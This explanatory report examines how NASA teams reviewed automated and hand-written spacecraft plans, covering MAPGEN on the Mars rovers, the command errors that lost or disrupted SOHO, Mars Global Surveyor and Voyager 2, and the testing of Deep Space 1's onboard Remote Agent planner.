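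An invented example shows what happened when somebody moved an activity. The rover has from 10:00 to 13:00 for a 60-minute panorama and a 30-minute spectrometer scan. MAPGEN has put the panorama first, and the screen shows the panorama from 10:00 to 11:00 and the scan from 11:30 to 12:00. Given that order, the panorama can start any time from 10:00 to 11:30, and the scan any time from 11:00 to 12:30.

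The tactical planner drags the panorama to 11:15. It now ends at 12:15, so MAPGEN delays the scan until 12:15. This is a constrained move, in which the program keeps the activity within its range and adjusts whatever depends on it. If the tactical planner wants the scan at 10:00, perhaps because the light is better then, a constrained move can only bring it to 11:00, immediately after the panorama.

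A "super-move" got around this by lifting the expedient constraints for the duration of the move. Bresina and colleagues explain that it was a small replanning operation. MAPGEN removed the dragged activity and its component steps from the plan, then searched for a plan that put the activity as close as possible to where the user dropped it. If the search failed, the plan stayed as it was. In the example, the scan goes to 10:00 and the panorama shifts to 10:30.

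The tactical planner had to suspect that an expedient constraint, an ordering the program had picked for convenience, was in the way in order to choose the right kind of move. When an activity would not move past 11:00 on the screen, the cause could be such a constraint, a flight rule or a scientist's requirement. A planner who mistook an expedient constraint for a flight rule might give up on a good change.

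### Why people rarely used "plan all"

MAPGEN gave its users a choice of how much to automate. A separate window called the hopper held requests that were not yet in the plan. "Plan all" left everything to the program, which searched for a plan with as much science as possible. With "plan selected goals", the tactical planner picked a few requests and MAPGEN found room for them in the existing plan. With "place selected goals", the tactical planner picked a single activity and also indicated roughly when it should happen.

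Bresina and colleagues report that "Plan all" produced plans with close to the maximum possible number of observations. But the plans tended to lack a structure that people found intuitive, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also often did worse on qualities that nobody had put into the domain model or the priorities. As a result, people rarely used the command.

Some of those missing qualities are easy to understand but hard to write down. When the rover can't do everything, scientists judge which combination of cuts would do the least harm. Engineers care about how resource use varies over the day, even when it stays within limits, and about how hard it will be to turn the plan into a command sequence. A program that scores plans only by counting observations could choose one that would take engineers all night to sequence.

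Tactical planners usually built the plan in pieces with "plan selected goals". Doing this repeatedly produced a plan similar to what "plan all" would have produced, but they found the process more intuitive. They could look at each addition and adjust it before continuing. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any time, which was useful as a deadline approached.

If the results were similar, much of the tactical planner's understanding of the plan probably came from building it. The planner knew why the panorama was at 10:00 because he or she had put it there, or had watched it move there to make room for something else. The scientists at the approval meeting saw only the finished plan, much as a tactical planner would after running "plan all", and relied on one person to explain it.

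The developers argued that the tactical planner had to understand the plan because somebody at the approval meeting might ask why an observation was missing or propose a small change. A tactical planner who didn't know how the plan fit together couldn't answer the question or tell what the change would disturb. Part of what made a plan good existed only in people's heads, so even with a better search, a person had to compare the plan with that knowledge. Early user tests also indicated that operators found a fully automatic plan too difficult to analyze, especially under time pressure.

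I find this argument convincing as an account of how the meeting worked.

It is less informative about safety. Neither the argument nor the user tests include a case where understanding a plan helped someone catch an error, or where someone missed an error because the plan was opaque.

The finding about "plan all" comes from MAPGEN's developers, who describe what they saw during operations. They don't report how often anyone used the command, and they ran no controlled comparison. The disuse is easy to believe, because developers have little reason to invent a claim that people avoided their most automated feature. The cause is less certain, because the plans were both hard to explain and worse on the qualities missing from the model. A better model might have brought "plan all" back into use if those qualities were the main problem, but it would have helped much less if people avoided the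 command mainly because its plans were hard to explain.

### Why an activity wouldn't fit

MAPGEN built a plan in pieces, so each new activity had to fit around the orderings already chosen for earlier ones, and sometimes it could not. MAPGEN also limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and rejected the activity when the search exceeded that limit. A rejected activity might therefore have fitted with a longer search.

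When planning failed, the tactical planner wanted to know why. Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues had listed explaining such failures among the work still to do. After more than a year of operations, Bresina and colleagues called the need for better explanations their clearest lesson.

When constraints conflicted, MAPGEN could give a kind of explanation by producing a minimal "nogood", a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but would be consistent if any one were removed. These reports were short while tactical planners were editing the scientists' constraints, and the planners found them useful at that stage. During planning, a report could list hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it, to debug the program.

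The reports grew so long partly because MAPGEN broke each activity into smaller steps. A measurement with an instrument on the arm involved moving the arm, switching on the instrument, collecting data and switching it off. If the length of the measurement contributed to a conflict, the report listed the constraints on every step. The report also listed expedient constraints between steps of different activities, which the tactical planner had never seen.

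Bresina and Morris analyze a case from the mission. The rover's arm carried two spectrometers, the APXS and the Mössbauer. The plan already contained an APXS measurement followed by a Mössbauer measurement, and the tactical planner tried to add another APXS measurement before them. MAPGEN could not fit it in. The conflict involved 49 links between time points in the mission's model, or 30 in the simplified model they used for their research.

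With the times converted from seconds, the conflict comes down to this:

- The new APXS measurement takes about 8 hours 39 minutes, so the existing one could start no earlier than 8 hours 39 minutes into the plan.
- The existing APXS measurement takes about 8 hours 11 minutes, and the Mössbauer measurement comes after it.
- An orbiter pass begins about 12 hours 28 minutes into the plan, at a pinned time.
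- MAPGEN has ordered the switching-on of the Mössbauer before the pass, because the two can't overlap.

To meet the time of the pass, the existing APXS measurement has to start within about 4 hours 7 minutes of the beginning of the plan. This allows about 11 minutes for preparing the Mössbauer and for the gap before the pass. The new measurement would push the start more than four and a half hours past that limit.

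Only the last item on the list was a choice, because the Mössbauer could just as well come on after the pass. When Bresina and Morris took the Mössbauer measurement out of the plan, added the new APXS measurement and put the Mössbauer back, MAPGEN placed it after the pass and everything fitted. The only obstacle to the tactical planner's request had been an order that MAPGEN picked earlier and did not display. The request itself broke no flight rule and no scientist's requirement.

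### Making the conflict reports shorter

Bresina and colleagues proposed compressing the reports. The program would first replace the steps inside an activity with the activity's total length. It would then merge runs of activity lengths and daily constraints, which the tactical planner should already know, so that the hidden orderings stood out. On examples from the mission, this typically made a report about ten times shorter. A compressed item might be puzzling, so they suggested letting the user expand it.

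Bresina and Morris later built a version of this into a standalone copy of MAPGEN. It reduced the 30 links in the spectrometer case to nine and then produced a short explanation in two parts. The first part showed how far the existing APXS measurement would have to move and which scientific constraints required this. The second showed that it could not move that far because of the order of the Mössbauer and the orbiter pass. The explanation gave few details of the older scientific constraints because Bresina and Morris assumed that the tactical planner already had a mental picture of them, but not of orderings made "behind the scenes".

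The program also recommended a way to resolve the conflict. It searched the conflict for pairs of activities that could not overlap and found two: the existing APXS measurement with the Mössbauer, and the Mössbauer with the orbiter pass. It then looked for a small set of activities that included at least one from each pair. The Mössbauer was in both, so the program recommended removing it, adding the new measurement and then putting the Mössbauer back.

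This advice could fail because the program did not test it before showing it, and removing one conflict might reveal another. The program therefore also suggested a more drastic alternative: switching off all the expedient constraints, moving the activities apart by hand and switching the constraints back on. If that failed too, the tactical planner would probably have to give up another activity, and choosing which one required scientific judgement.

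Nobody had tested whether the explanations helped. Bresina and Morris wanted to run a user study, but the few people who could take part were busy operating rovers. The tenfold compression measures only length, and a report cut from 300 items to 30 may still be too long for someone with a meeting in an hour. The spectrometer case is more encouraging because the short explanation identified the ordering that the tactical planner needed to change. Finding out how much such explanations improve people's decisions would take controlled studies.

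### What the teams changed later

Over the next few years, the rover teams left fewer planning decisions to MAPGEN. Barrett and colleagues report that planning the activities for a single sol at first took up to four hours. Engineers then began drafting a skeleton plan in a spreadsheet, with blocks of time for science and an estimate of the energy left at the end. Drafting the skeleton often took less than 15 minutes, and the team could often plan up to three sols from it in under 45 minutes.

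By 2009, people usually used the Constraint Editor to specify that the scientific activities run one after another within these blocks. MAPGEN still added heating and worked out when the computer had to be awake, but the tactical planner often only had to inspect the plan. If energy ran short, the planner deleted or shortened an activity and moved others earlier to fill the gap. Because people had set the order in advance, the program made fewer arbitrary choices for anyone to puzzle over.

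The fixed order made large changes harder. Moving an activity from one sol to another violated many of the constraints the team had just entered, so people rarely asked for it. The teams had given up some freedom to rearrange the plan in return for speed and a plan that was easy to follow. Barrett and colleagues present the spreadsheet mainly as a way to save time, but it probably also helped with the problem of unexplained plans.

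NASA's next planning tools changed how people worked with the planning software. Specialists in human-computer interaction from Ames had watched the rover teams work for 90 days. In *The design of efficient ground software tools*, McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006) concluded that MAPGEN's technology was solid but that too little attention to its users had held it back. McCurdy and Vera were not fully independent judges, since they had also co-written an earlier paper presenting MAPGEN. They were working on its successor, SPIFe, which NASA chose for the Phoenix lander and the Curiosity rover.

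In SPIFe, the user could put activities almost anywhere. The planner listed any violations and tried to explain them, but it changed nothing until the user clicked "Fix Violations". It then marked every activity it had moved and showed what had changed, and the user could undo the repair. Aghevli and colleagues explain that people found it disconcerting when activities jumped around for no apparent reason, even when the jump corrected a real fault.

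SPIFe also let people work on a plan that broke the planner's rules. MAPGEN did not allow this because EUROPA could not work out the consequences of constraints in an inconsistent plan. This ability was useful to rover teams because they sometimes waived a flight rule, and sometimes the model had a mistake that nobody could correct before the uplink. People also build plans in a disorderly way, and a half-finished plan may break several rules before the last activity is in place.

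A plan on MAPGEN's screen always satisfied the constraints in EUROPA's network, but a SPIFe plan could reach the approval meeting with violations in it. Some would be deliberate and others oversights, so reviewers also had to go through the list of violations and ask about each one.

The developers also tried to keep the planner's model consistent with the mission's documents. For Spirit and Opportunity, mission staff described the rover's activities in an Activity Dictionary, and a planning expert wrote a separate model for MAPGEN by hand. The model often didn't match the dictionary, so for Curiosity the developers planned to generate the model directly from it. The Phoenix team had a tight budget and some reluctance to rely on automated planning, so it used the planner mainly to check and repair the timing that people had specified. This didn't require a model of the spacecraft.

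## Command errors that passed human review

Rover teams worried about plans that nobody could explain, but reviewers also miss mistakes in commands their colleagues wrote. Such mistakes cut off contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998, the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in 2006 and the Voyager 2 probe in 2023. Engineers recovered SOHO and Voyager 2 but never regained contact with Mars Global Surveyor.

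### SOHO: a new function under an old name

SOHO, a joint mission of NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), had three gyroscopes that measured how fast it was rolling. Gyro A was used to control the roll in safe mode, Gyro B triggered an alarm if the spacecraft rolled too fast, and Gyro C sent measurements to the main attitude computer. Gyroscopes wear out, so in early 1997 the operations team, which worked for a NASA contractor, changed some stored command procedures to run the gyroscopes less.

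The joint NASA/ESA (1998) investigation board found a critical omission in one of these changes. Safe mode needed Gyro A to be spinning, so whenever the team stopped the gyro, they also had to enable a software function that would restart it if SOHO entered safe mode. The usual shutdown procedure, IRU-REST, enabled that function. In February 1997 someone on the team added another way to stop Gyro A, as an option in a procedure called A_CONFIG_N, and left out the command that enabled the restart.

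The team tested its procedure changes on a simulator, but nobody walked through the code and nobody outside the team reviewed it. ESA, NASA's own staff and Matra Marconi Space, the company that led the building of SOHO, did not know that A_CONFIG_N had changed. A Matra engineer had told the team by email that it must re-enable the restart function every time it stopped Gyro A, but that exchange was about changes to IRU-REST and its companion start-up procedure. The engineer, the only person known to have stated this rule, never saw A_CONFIG_N, which stopped Gyro A without re-enabling the function.

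The error had no effect for sixteen months because nobody used the new option. In June 1998, a scheduling problem with the antennas on Earth led the team to put a gyro calibration and a thruster manoeuvre on the same day. The new script for that day used A_CONFIG_N to stop Gyro A, although there was no reason to stop any gyro for the manoeuvre.

The script listed procedures by name. A_CONFIG_N had originally only reconfigured the gyros after a calibration, and it kept its name after it was changed, so a reviewer who skimmed the list would have seen nothing odd. Reading the commands in the procedure would have revealed the change, but the two specialists who knew the spacecraft best, one from ESA and one from Matra Marconi Space, did not know the computer language the team used for its procedures.

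At 7:16 p.m. US Eastern time on 24 June, SOHO went into safe mode because an error in a different procedure had left Gyro B on a setting that made the roll look twenty times faster than it was. The team found and corrected the setting but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. That may have been easier to miss because the wrong setting fully explained the alarm.

As SOHO came out of safe mode, its computer took its roll readings from the stationary Gyro A. It fired the thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist, which made the spacecraft spin. Gyro B detected the spin and triggered safe mode again at 10:35 p.m. Gyro A showed no roll while Gyro B showed a changing roll, and the team decided that Gyro B was broken and switched it off. With no working roll sensor in the safety system, SOHO spun out of control, and the team lost its signal at 12:43 a.m.

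The NASA/ESA board concluded that the team would have prevented the loss if it had checked, at any time in those five hours, whether Gyro A was spinning. The team's own script included this check. The team also had time, because the designers had built safe mode to keep SOHO safe for at least 48 hours. Standard procedure called for a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but the team switched off Gyro B without one.

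According to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998), by December SOHO was pointing at the Sun with all its instruments on. It no longer had a backup roll gyro.

### Mars Global Surveyor: a correction to the wrong address

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor after the spacecraft had operated for ten years. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal NASA board, traces the loss to an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy.

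The orbiter had two redundant control systems, each with its own copy of the direction for pointing the main antenna in an emergency. In September 2005 the team updated the two copies at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but a later memory readout revealed it, and in June 2006 the team sent a correction.

The team specified the wrong memory addresses. The upload removed the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the emergency antenna direction. Neither fault had any visible effect for five months.

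On 2 November 2006 the team sent a command to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun to control their temperature. With the limits gone, one array ran into its mechanical stop. The onboard software classified the array as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the software treated this as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the full load. Controllers could not see any of this because the antenna no longer pointed at Earth. Both batteries were probably empty within twelve hours.

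The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It did not state who had checked the June upload, or what they had compared it with. A command that writes a number to the wrong address looks much like a correct one, so it would probably have passed a format check. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to look up what the spacecraft stored at that address.

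Another full memory readout after the correction might have exposed the damage in time to repair it. The board said the mission should have reviewed its control parameters periodically. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff over four extensions, but the board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss.

### Voyager 2: a corrected command that stayed on Earth

Voyager 2's controllers sent a command containing an error that a review had already found. They prepared the command in July 2023 to point the antenna more closely at Earth. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, explains in Cosmos' *How did NASA lose and recover Voyager 2?* that the review found a wrong parameter and the team built a corrected version, but then "accidentally sent the earlier version". The antenna turned two degrees away from Earth, and Voyager 2 could no longer receive commands or return data.

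The Voyager 2 error took effect immediately, and its damage was easier to undo than SOHO's. An antenna in Australia used a stronger signal than usual to command the spacecraft to turn back towards Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and NASA regained full communications on 4 August. If the command had failed, the spacecraft would have realigned itself automatically in October.

Dodd gave this account in an interview while her team was still investigating, so it is less firm than the findings of a finished inquiry. In its public statement, NASA attributed the mispointing only to "a series of planned commands". But Dodd also admitted that the team had already found the error, which she had little obvious reason to invent.

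Sending mistakes have happened on other missions. On the solar probe Ulysses, a mission controller twice accidentally resent the same operational command, according to NASA's *Duplicate Transmission of Operational Command (2002)* (2004). Reviewing the command's contents cannot prevent this error, because the contents are correct.

Phobos 1, a Soviet Mars probe lost in 1988, is a much weaker example of failed review than SOHO. A faulty command reportedly disabled the attitude control that kept its solar panels facing the Sun. Popular accounts add that a controller left a single character out of the command and sent it without the required computer check, but these details are less well established. The accounts differ about the missing character and seldom cite an investigation report.

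### Where the checks failed

The incidents involve four kinds of failure, and SOHO's loss combined three of them.

| Failure | Examples | A check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| A local change had an effect elsewhere | SOHO's A_CONFIG_N, Mars Global Surveyor's memory upload | Trace what else depends on the thing being changed, including emergency functions |
| People had a wrong picture of the spacecraft's state | SOHO's stopped Gyro A | Confirm the state from telemetry before sending a command that relies on it |
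| Someone sent the wrong file, or sent a file twice | Voyager 2, Ulysses | Compare the outgoing file with the approved version and the record of what has gone |
| People skipped or shortened a review | SOHO's procedure change and the decision to switch off Gyro B | Block the change or command until someone records the review |

The local changes were particularly hard to spot because they damaged functions that the spacecraft would use only in an emergency. In partial-order planning terms, stopping Gyro A undid a condition that safe mode needed. But safe mode was not an action in the day's script, so the change violated no requirement in the script. A reviewer could have checked every step against every other and found no conflict. A planning program would also have found none unless its domain model included safe mode and its dependencies.

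SOHO's team had changed several procedures and considered each change separately, which did not help. The NASA/ESA board found little sign that anyone had asked how the changes might affect the spacecraft's reliability or its emergency modes. Two earlier safe-mode entries had also started with ground software problems, and the team had postponed a recommended review of all its software and procedures because other work took priority.

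NASA's *Uplink Command Errors (A Cornerstone Lesson)* (2005) describes a review of JPL's uplink process after commanding problems on four missions, including Mars Global Surveyor. Its two most important recommendations were to give each command a unique and clear identifier and to provide regular training in command processes. A unique identifier for each version of A_CONFIG_N would have given SOHO's reviewers a reason to look at its contents, but an identifier on Voyager 2's corrected file would have helped only if somebody had checked it when sending the file.

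NASA reported that command errors became less frequent on later JPL missions, but its summary of the lesson includes no figures. The year after NASA published the lesson, an upload led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor.

### How often command files contain errors

Three famous accidents reveal little about how often reviewers miss something. JPL staff have tried to measure this more systematically, using the term "command file error". *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition, which covers a mistake in a file sent to a spacecraft, a mistake in preparing or delivering a file, and a failure to send a file that should have been sent. Harmless mistakes count equally with those that end a mission.

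An older JPL study, *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, examined 1,580 anomaly reports from Voyager and the Venus orbiter Magellan, covering 1977 to 1991, and classified 38 per cent of the errors as human. This figure is a share of reported problems, not of commands, and some of the human errors may not have involved commands.

Meshkat, in *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, compared the number of errors in each month of a mission with the team's activity. Errors correlated with the number of files sent (0.57) and the novelty of the operations (0.53), and more weakly with the number of individual commands (0.31). The number of files and novelty together accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in errors.

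If each file carries some risk, sending more files should lead to more errors. The effect of novelty is harder to separate from the effect of file count, because JPL's teams also tended to send more files during unfamiliar operations. The SOHO case is consistent with a link between novelty and errors. Its team had compressed several activities into a continuous sequence for the first time, with a new script and an option that nobody had used before.

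Meshkat also gives error probabilities for different phases of a mission:

| Phase | Modelled probability of a command error |
|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.78% |
| Early phase or critical events | 1.84% |
| Average | 1.65% |

At the average rate, a team would make about one error in every 60 files. These percentages are estimates rather than measurements. They come from a Bayesian network, which combines estimated probabilities for causes such as poor training or inadequate simulation. Another of Meshkat's models, a spreadsheet that teams used to judge whether their error rates were normal, adds 50 per cent to the risk when novelty is high. By comparison, the network's figure for early and critical phases is more than double its figure for cruise. The two models use different categories, so they need not agree exactly, but the gap is a reason not to treat any of the numbers as precise.

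NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) reports that most command file errors came from a combination of "hard" factors, such as software and procedures, and "soft" factors, meaning human error. In Meshkat's network, making procedures more useful to the people following them offered more than twice the potential improvement of any other basic factor. This result also comes from a model, not from a trial of better procedures.

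There is little published evidence on error rates, and even less on how review affects them. None of this work measures how well review performs. Meshkat's comparison includes the number of files, commands and command blocks, the team's activity and the novelty of the work, but not the number of reviewers or the time they had.

This is partly because a successful review leaves little trace. If an engineer notices a wrong number in a draft and a colleague corrects it, the episode looks like ordinary editing, with nothing surprising to report. The public learned that Voyager 2's reviewers had found a wrong parameter only because the team then sent the wrong file.

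Command errors that pass review are difficult to interpret without a count of the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose that one file in every hundred reaches a spacecraft with a mistake. The engineers might have written two faulty files, of which reviewers caught one, or twenty, of which reviewers caught nineteen. The reviewers would have caught half the faulty files in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, but the reported error rate would be the same. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors.

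### Does automatic generation help?

Software can take over some checks without much loss of safety when the spacecraft's design limits the harm a command can do. Brooks and Torgerson, in *Increases in Efficiency and Enhancements to the Mars Observer Non-stored Commanding Process*, describe a class of instrument commands that managers scrutinised even though they could not endanger the Mars Observer spacecraft. At the volume expected once the mission began mapping Mars, the process would have taken 34 hours of staff time and produced 120 items of paperwork every day.

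A working group recommended that managers stop reviewing these commands. Scripts would check the simplest ones, about 85 per cent of the total, for correct format, permitted values and the right destination instrument. This would cut processing time from an hour or more per file to fifteen minutes at most. Brooks and Torgerson say the change also reduced risk, but the mission lost the spacecraft in August 1993, before mapping began, and could not fully evaluate the new process. The scripts would not have caught an error like Mars Global Surveyor's if the wrong address was within the permitted values.

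Orbital Express offers more direct evidence about automatic planning. In this 2007 demonstration, run by the US military research agency DARPA, a servicing spacecraft called ASTRO captured a satellite called NextSat and transferred fuel and a battery between them. The ground team planned the operations with ASPEN, a scheduler from JPL, and reportedly never sent a misconfigured command. *An ASPEN Application*, by Chouinard, Knight and colleagues, does not make this claim, but it reports that the mission met all its success criteria and explains how the team made its plans.

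Operations staff wrote each procedure as a table of steps and durations in Microsoft Word. A script read the table, worked out how each step would affect memory, power and communications, and generated a model for ASPEN. People then tested the model and corrected it by hand where necessary. Nested procedures needed a manual syntax check first. The script could not represent choices missing from the table, so people sometimes had to add them afterwards.

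The team drafted a plan between 24 and 7 days ahead and revised it the day before it ran. That day, a planner received the latest list of lost and newly available radio contacts, updated the model if the procedure had changed, and moved activities to fit. ASPEN tracked energy, memory and contact times. Unlike MAPGEN, it could work on a plan that still contained conflicts, so repairing a plan after losing a contact was quicker. The daily routine also included checking that the plan matched what the team expected.

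This process removed some opportunities for error because nobody had to recalculate the effects of every step by hand when a contact disappeared. But people wrote the procedures, corrected the models and checked the plans. Even if the team sent no misconfigured command, the people and the software produced that result together, and there was no similar mission without ASPEN to compare it with. "Misconfigured" also seems narrower than JPL's definition of a command file error, which includes omitted files and process mistakes.

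A clean record might also be luck. If errors occurred independently, a team with the average error probability in Meshkat's network, 1.65 per cent per file, would have about a 19 per cent chance of sending 100 files without a mistake. That chance would fall to 5 per cent at about 180 files. Chouinard and colleagues do not report how many files the Orbital Express team sent.

Automatic generation would probably have helped with some of the earlier accidents more than others. A program that looked up memory addresses by name could have prevented Mars Global Surveyor's correction from being written to the wrong locations, if its address table was correct. An automated planner could have added the missing command to SOHO's procedure, but only if its model contained the rule about restarting Gyro A, which the person who changed the procedure did not know. Voyager 2's controllers already had a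 correct command, so they needed a check on which file was going to the antenna.

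## Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1: plans executed without human review

In May 1999, software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe planned the probe's activities and carried them out without anyone on Earth approving the plans. A few years later, NASA installed a planner on Earth Observing-1, an Earth-imaging satellite, to schedule its observations and ground contacts. Engineers on both missions extensively reviewed the planner, its model of the spacecraft and its test results instead of each new plan.

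### Goals sent up, plans made on board

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. They included an ion engine, which fires continuously for long periods, and Remote Agent, the planning software that engineers at Ames and JPL had written.

Operators normally send a deep-space probe a list of commands with exact times, but they gave Remote Agent goals. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

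The first plan came about in four steps:

1. The executive, the program that ran the plans, put the probe in an idle state that it could hold indefinitely without harm. It then requested a plan and supplied the probe's current state.
2. A program called the mission manager selected the goals for the next stretch of time.
3. The planner worked out which activities would achieve those goals. It queried the navigation software for asteroids to photograph, and the attitude control software for the length of each turn.
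4. The executive broke the activities down into commands and issued them.

A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. If a device failed while the plan was running, a diagnosis program called Livingstone looked for a repair. If it found none that worked, the executive dropped the plan, returned the probe to the idle state and requested another plan.

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports that people had no opportunity to intervene between planning and execution on Deep Space 1. The team had meant to start more cautiously, with a 12-hour trial of a plan made on Earth. But a fault on the probe on 6 May delayed them by about a week, and managers needed another week to prepare for an asteroid encounter, so the team skipped the trial and went straight to a two-day scenario with onboard planning.

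### Tokens on parallel timelines

The planner represented the probe as a set of timelines, one for each part or property that changes over time, such as the engine or the direction the probe faces. Each timeline was a sequence of tokens, and each token was a stretch of time covering one action or one state. The planner did not distinguish between actions and states, so turning the probe and keeping it still were both tokens (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, 2000).

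This is a simplified piece of a plan, with time running from left to right:

| Timeline | Earlier | Middle | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Standby | Thrust in direction B | Standby |
| Attitude | Turn from A to B | Point in direction B | Turn from B to C |

The domain model contained rules about which tokens must accompany each other. The rule for thrusting, as printed by Bernard and colleagues, requires the engine to be in standby immediately before and after, the probe to point in one direction throughout, and 2,416 watts of power. When the planner added a thrust token, it therefore had to find or add a pointing token that covered the same period. The pointing token required a turn before it, and the planner continued until it had met every token's requirements.

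The result was a flexible plan, so if a turn took a few minutes longer than expected, the thrust could start later.

A person reviewing one of these plans would have had to check 50 to 80 tokens and the 90 to 134 constraints between them. The reviewer would not have seen the commands, because the executive chose them as it ran the plan.

### What engineers checked instead

Smith and colleagues write that a planner can fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing no plan in the time allowed. The second failure was easy to test for. To test for the first, the team needed a definition of "correct" that didn't come from the planner's own model, since a plan can follow a faulty model perfectly.

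The planning team wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, a formal notation that a program can check. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the same requirements in English. A checking program, called an oracle, then checked every test plan and reported any requirement the plan broke.

One of the probe's rules was that the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting. An engineer can judge that rule without knowing about planners. The oracle then looked for any picture token that overlapped a thrust token, and could check hundreds of plans this way. It also automatically translated the model's own constraints into logic to confirm that the planner had obeyed them.

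Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't foolproof. The engineers might have forgotten a requirement, or they might have approved an English sentence that didn't match the logic the oracle tested.

### Choosing the test cases

The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the length of each turn. The team chose two to ten values for each parameter. This gives about 30 billion combinations, although some could never occur.

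To keep the number of tests manageable, the team made sure that every pair of values appeared together in at least one test. For example, three on/off settings have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair: one with everything off, and three with exactly two settings on. These four tests will expose any fault that depends on one or two settings, but will miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

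When a test of this kind failed, the cause was often hard to identify because so many values differed from the normal case. The team therefore made a second set of tests, each changing a single value in a scenario known to work.

Smith and colleagues report 289 cases in all, though their own breakdown adds up to 267: 126 for pairs, 119 for single values and 22 for the planner's connections to other software. One round of testing took nearly six work-weeks:

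| Task | Work-weeks |
|---|---|
| Updating and debugging the tests and tools | 3.0 |
| Running the tests and the oracles | 0.1 |
| Reviewing the oracles' output | 1.5 |
| Filing and closing bug reports | 1.0 |

Human labour therefore limited how many cases the team could use. Much of that labour went into keeping up with changes to the domain model and the planner's inputs. The oracle could detect that a plan had broken a requirement, but a person had to work out the cause.

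The two systematic sets of tests found most of the known bugs in the planner:

| Kind of bug | Found by single-value tests | Found only by pair tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Connections to other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| The planner's underlying program | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The systematic tests caught 88 per cent of the bugs in the first two rows but only about half of those in the other rows. These figures cover only the bugs that somebody eventually found, and nobody knows how many remained.

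### People still read some plans

Engineers responsible for the probe's subsystems read execution traces (records of what the software did in a test) for the scenarios they expected to fly. A program also checked these runs against the flight rules. This was a form of plan review, but the engineers on Earth were judging sample plans, and the planner would make the real ones later.

According to Bernard and colleagues, the ground team was less comfortable with the planner than with Remote Agent's other main parts. The developers therefore ran an identical planner on Earth, using the probe's telemetry, to predict what the onboard planner would do.

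Operators could also intervene during the flight. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, reports that the developers' first prototype automated as much as possible. After the developers began working with ground operators, they added ways for people to edit the goals, correct the software's information about the probe and send low-level commands.

The most important safeguard was a single command, sent from the ground or by the probe's own fault protection, that would disable Remote Agent completely. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues reason in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that, with this safeguard, Remote Agent could endanger the probe only by using too much memory, computing time or radio capacity, or by issuing an improper command. The team tested the first risk by running a script that used up those resources. They addressed the second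 with the flight-rule checks and the engineers' reading of the traces.

As the flight approached, the developers became reluctant to change the software, even to fix known bugs. A review board received 66 change requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Each fix would have required more testing than the team had time for, so the board often preferred to leave the bug in and choose a scenario that avoided it.

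### Problems the tests missed before the flight

In March 1999 the mission's managers told the team not to switch off the camera and to use far less thrust. The team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the slack between activities. Without that slack, the planner sometimes kept retrying the same options until its time ran out.

The formal tests had not prepared the team for this. They were based on the assumption that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, when some could take over an hour. They had also missed a bug that depended on three quantities: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Testing every pair of values can't reliably find such a bug, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software.

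There was no time to redo the whole test suite for the new scenario, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. The two days contained 172,800 possible start times, one for each second. Engineers who knew the model worked out 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those times and found two more bugs.

They also found that the planner would fail to produce a plan at about 0.5 per cent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. This was tolerable because the probe could wait safely in its idle state, and the team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if it happened.

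### The planner takes an unfamiliar path

Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May and began to make its first plan. The developers watched a graph of how far the planner had got against how many possibilities it had tried. In a test on Earth the day before, the line had stayed close to a 45-degree diagonal, which meant that the planner seldom had to undo a choice. On the probe, the planner kept undoing its choices.

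The conditions on the probe and the testbed were supposed to be practically identical, so the difference in the planner's behavior worried the developers. The planner then produced a correct plan. The developers later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that did not match the one on the testbed, so the planner on the probe had been solving a slightly different problem.

Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomous spacecraft. They take the episode as evidence that the planner could handle late changes to its goals. That seems fair, although one success is not much evidence.

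The episode also shows how reviewing a preview can fail, since anyone who approved the plan from the ground test would have approved the wrong list of asteroids. Comparing the two files would have been more useful than studying the plan.

### The deadlock

The probe then dealt with a simulated camera fault, made a new plan, photographed asteroids and started its ion engine. At about 7:00 a.m. on 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off on time. The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger, but the executive had stopped advancing through the plan. Operators used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run.

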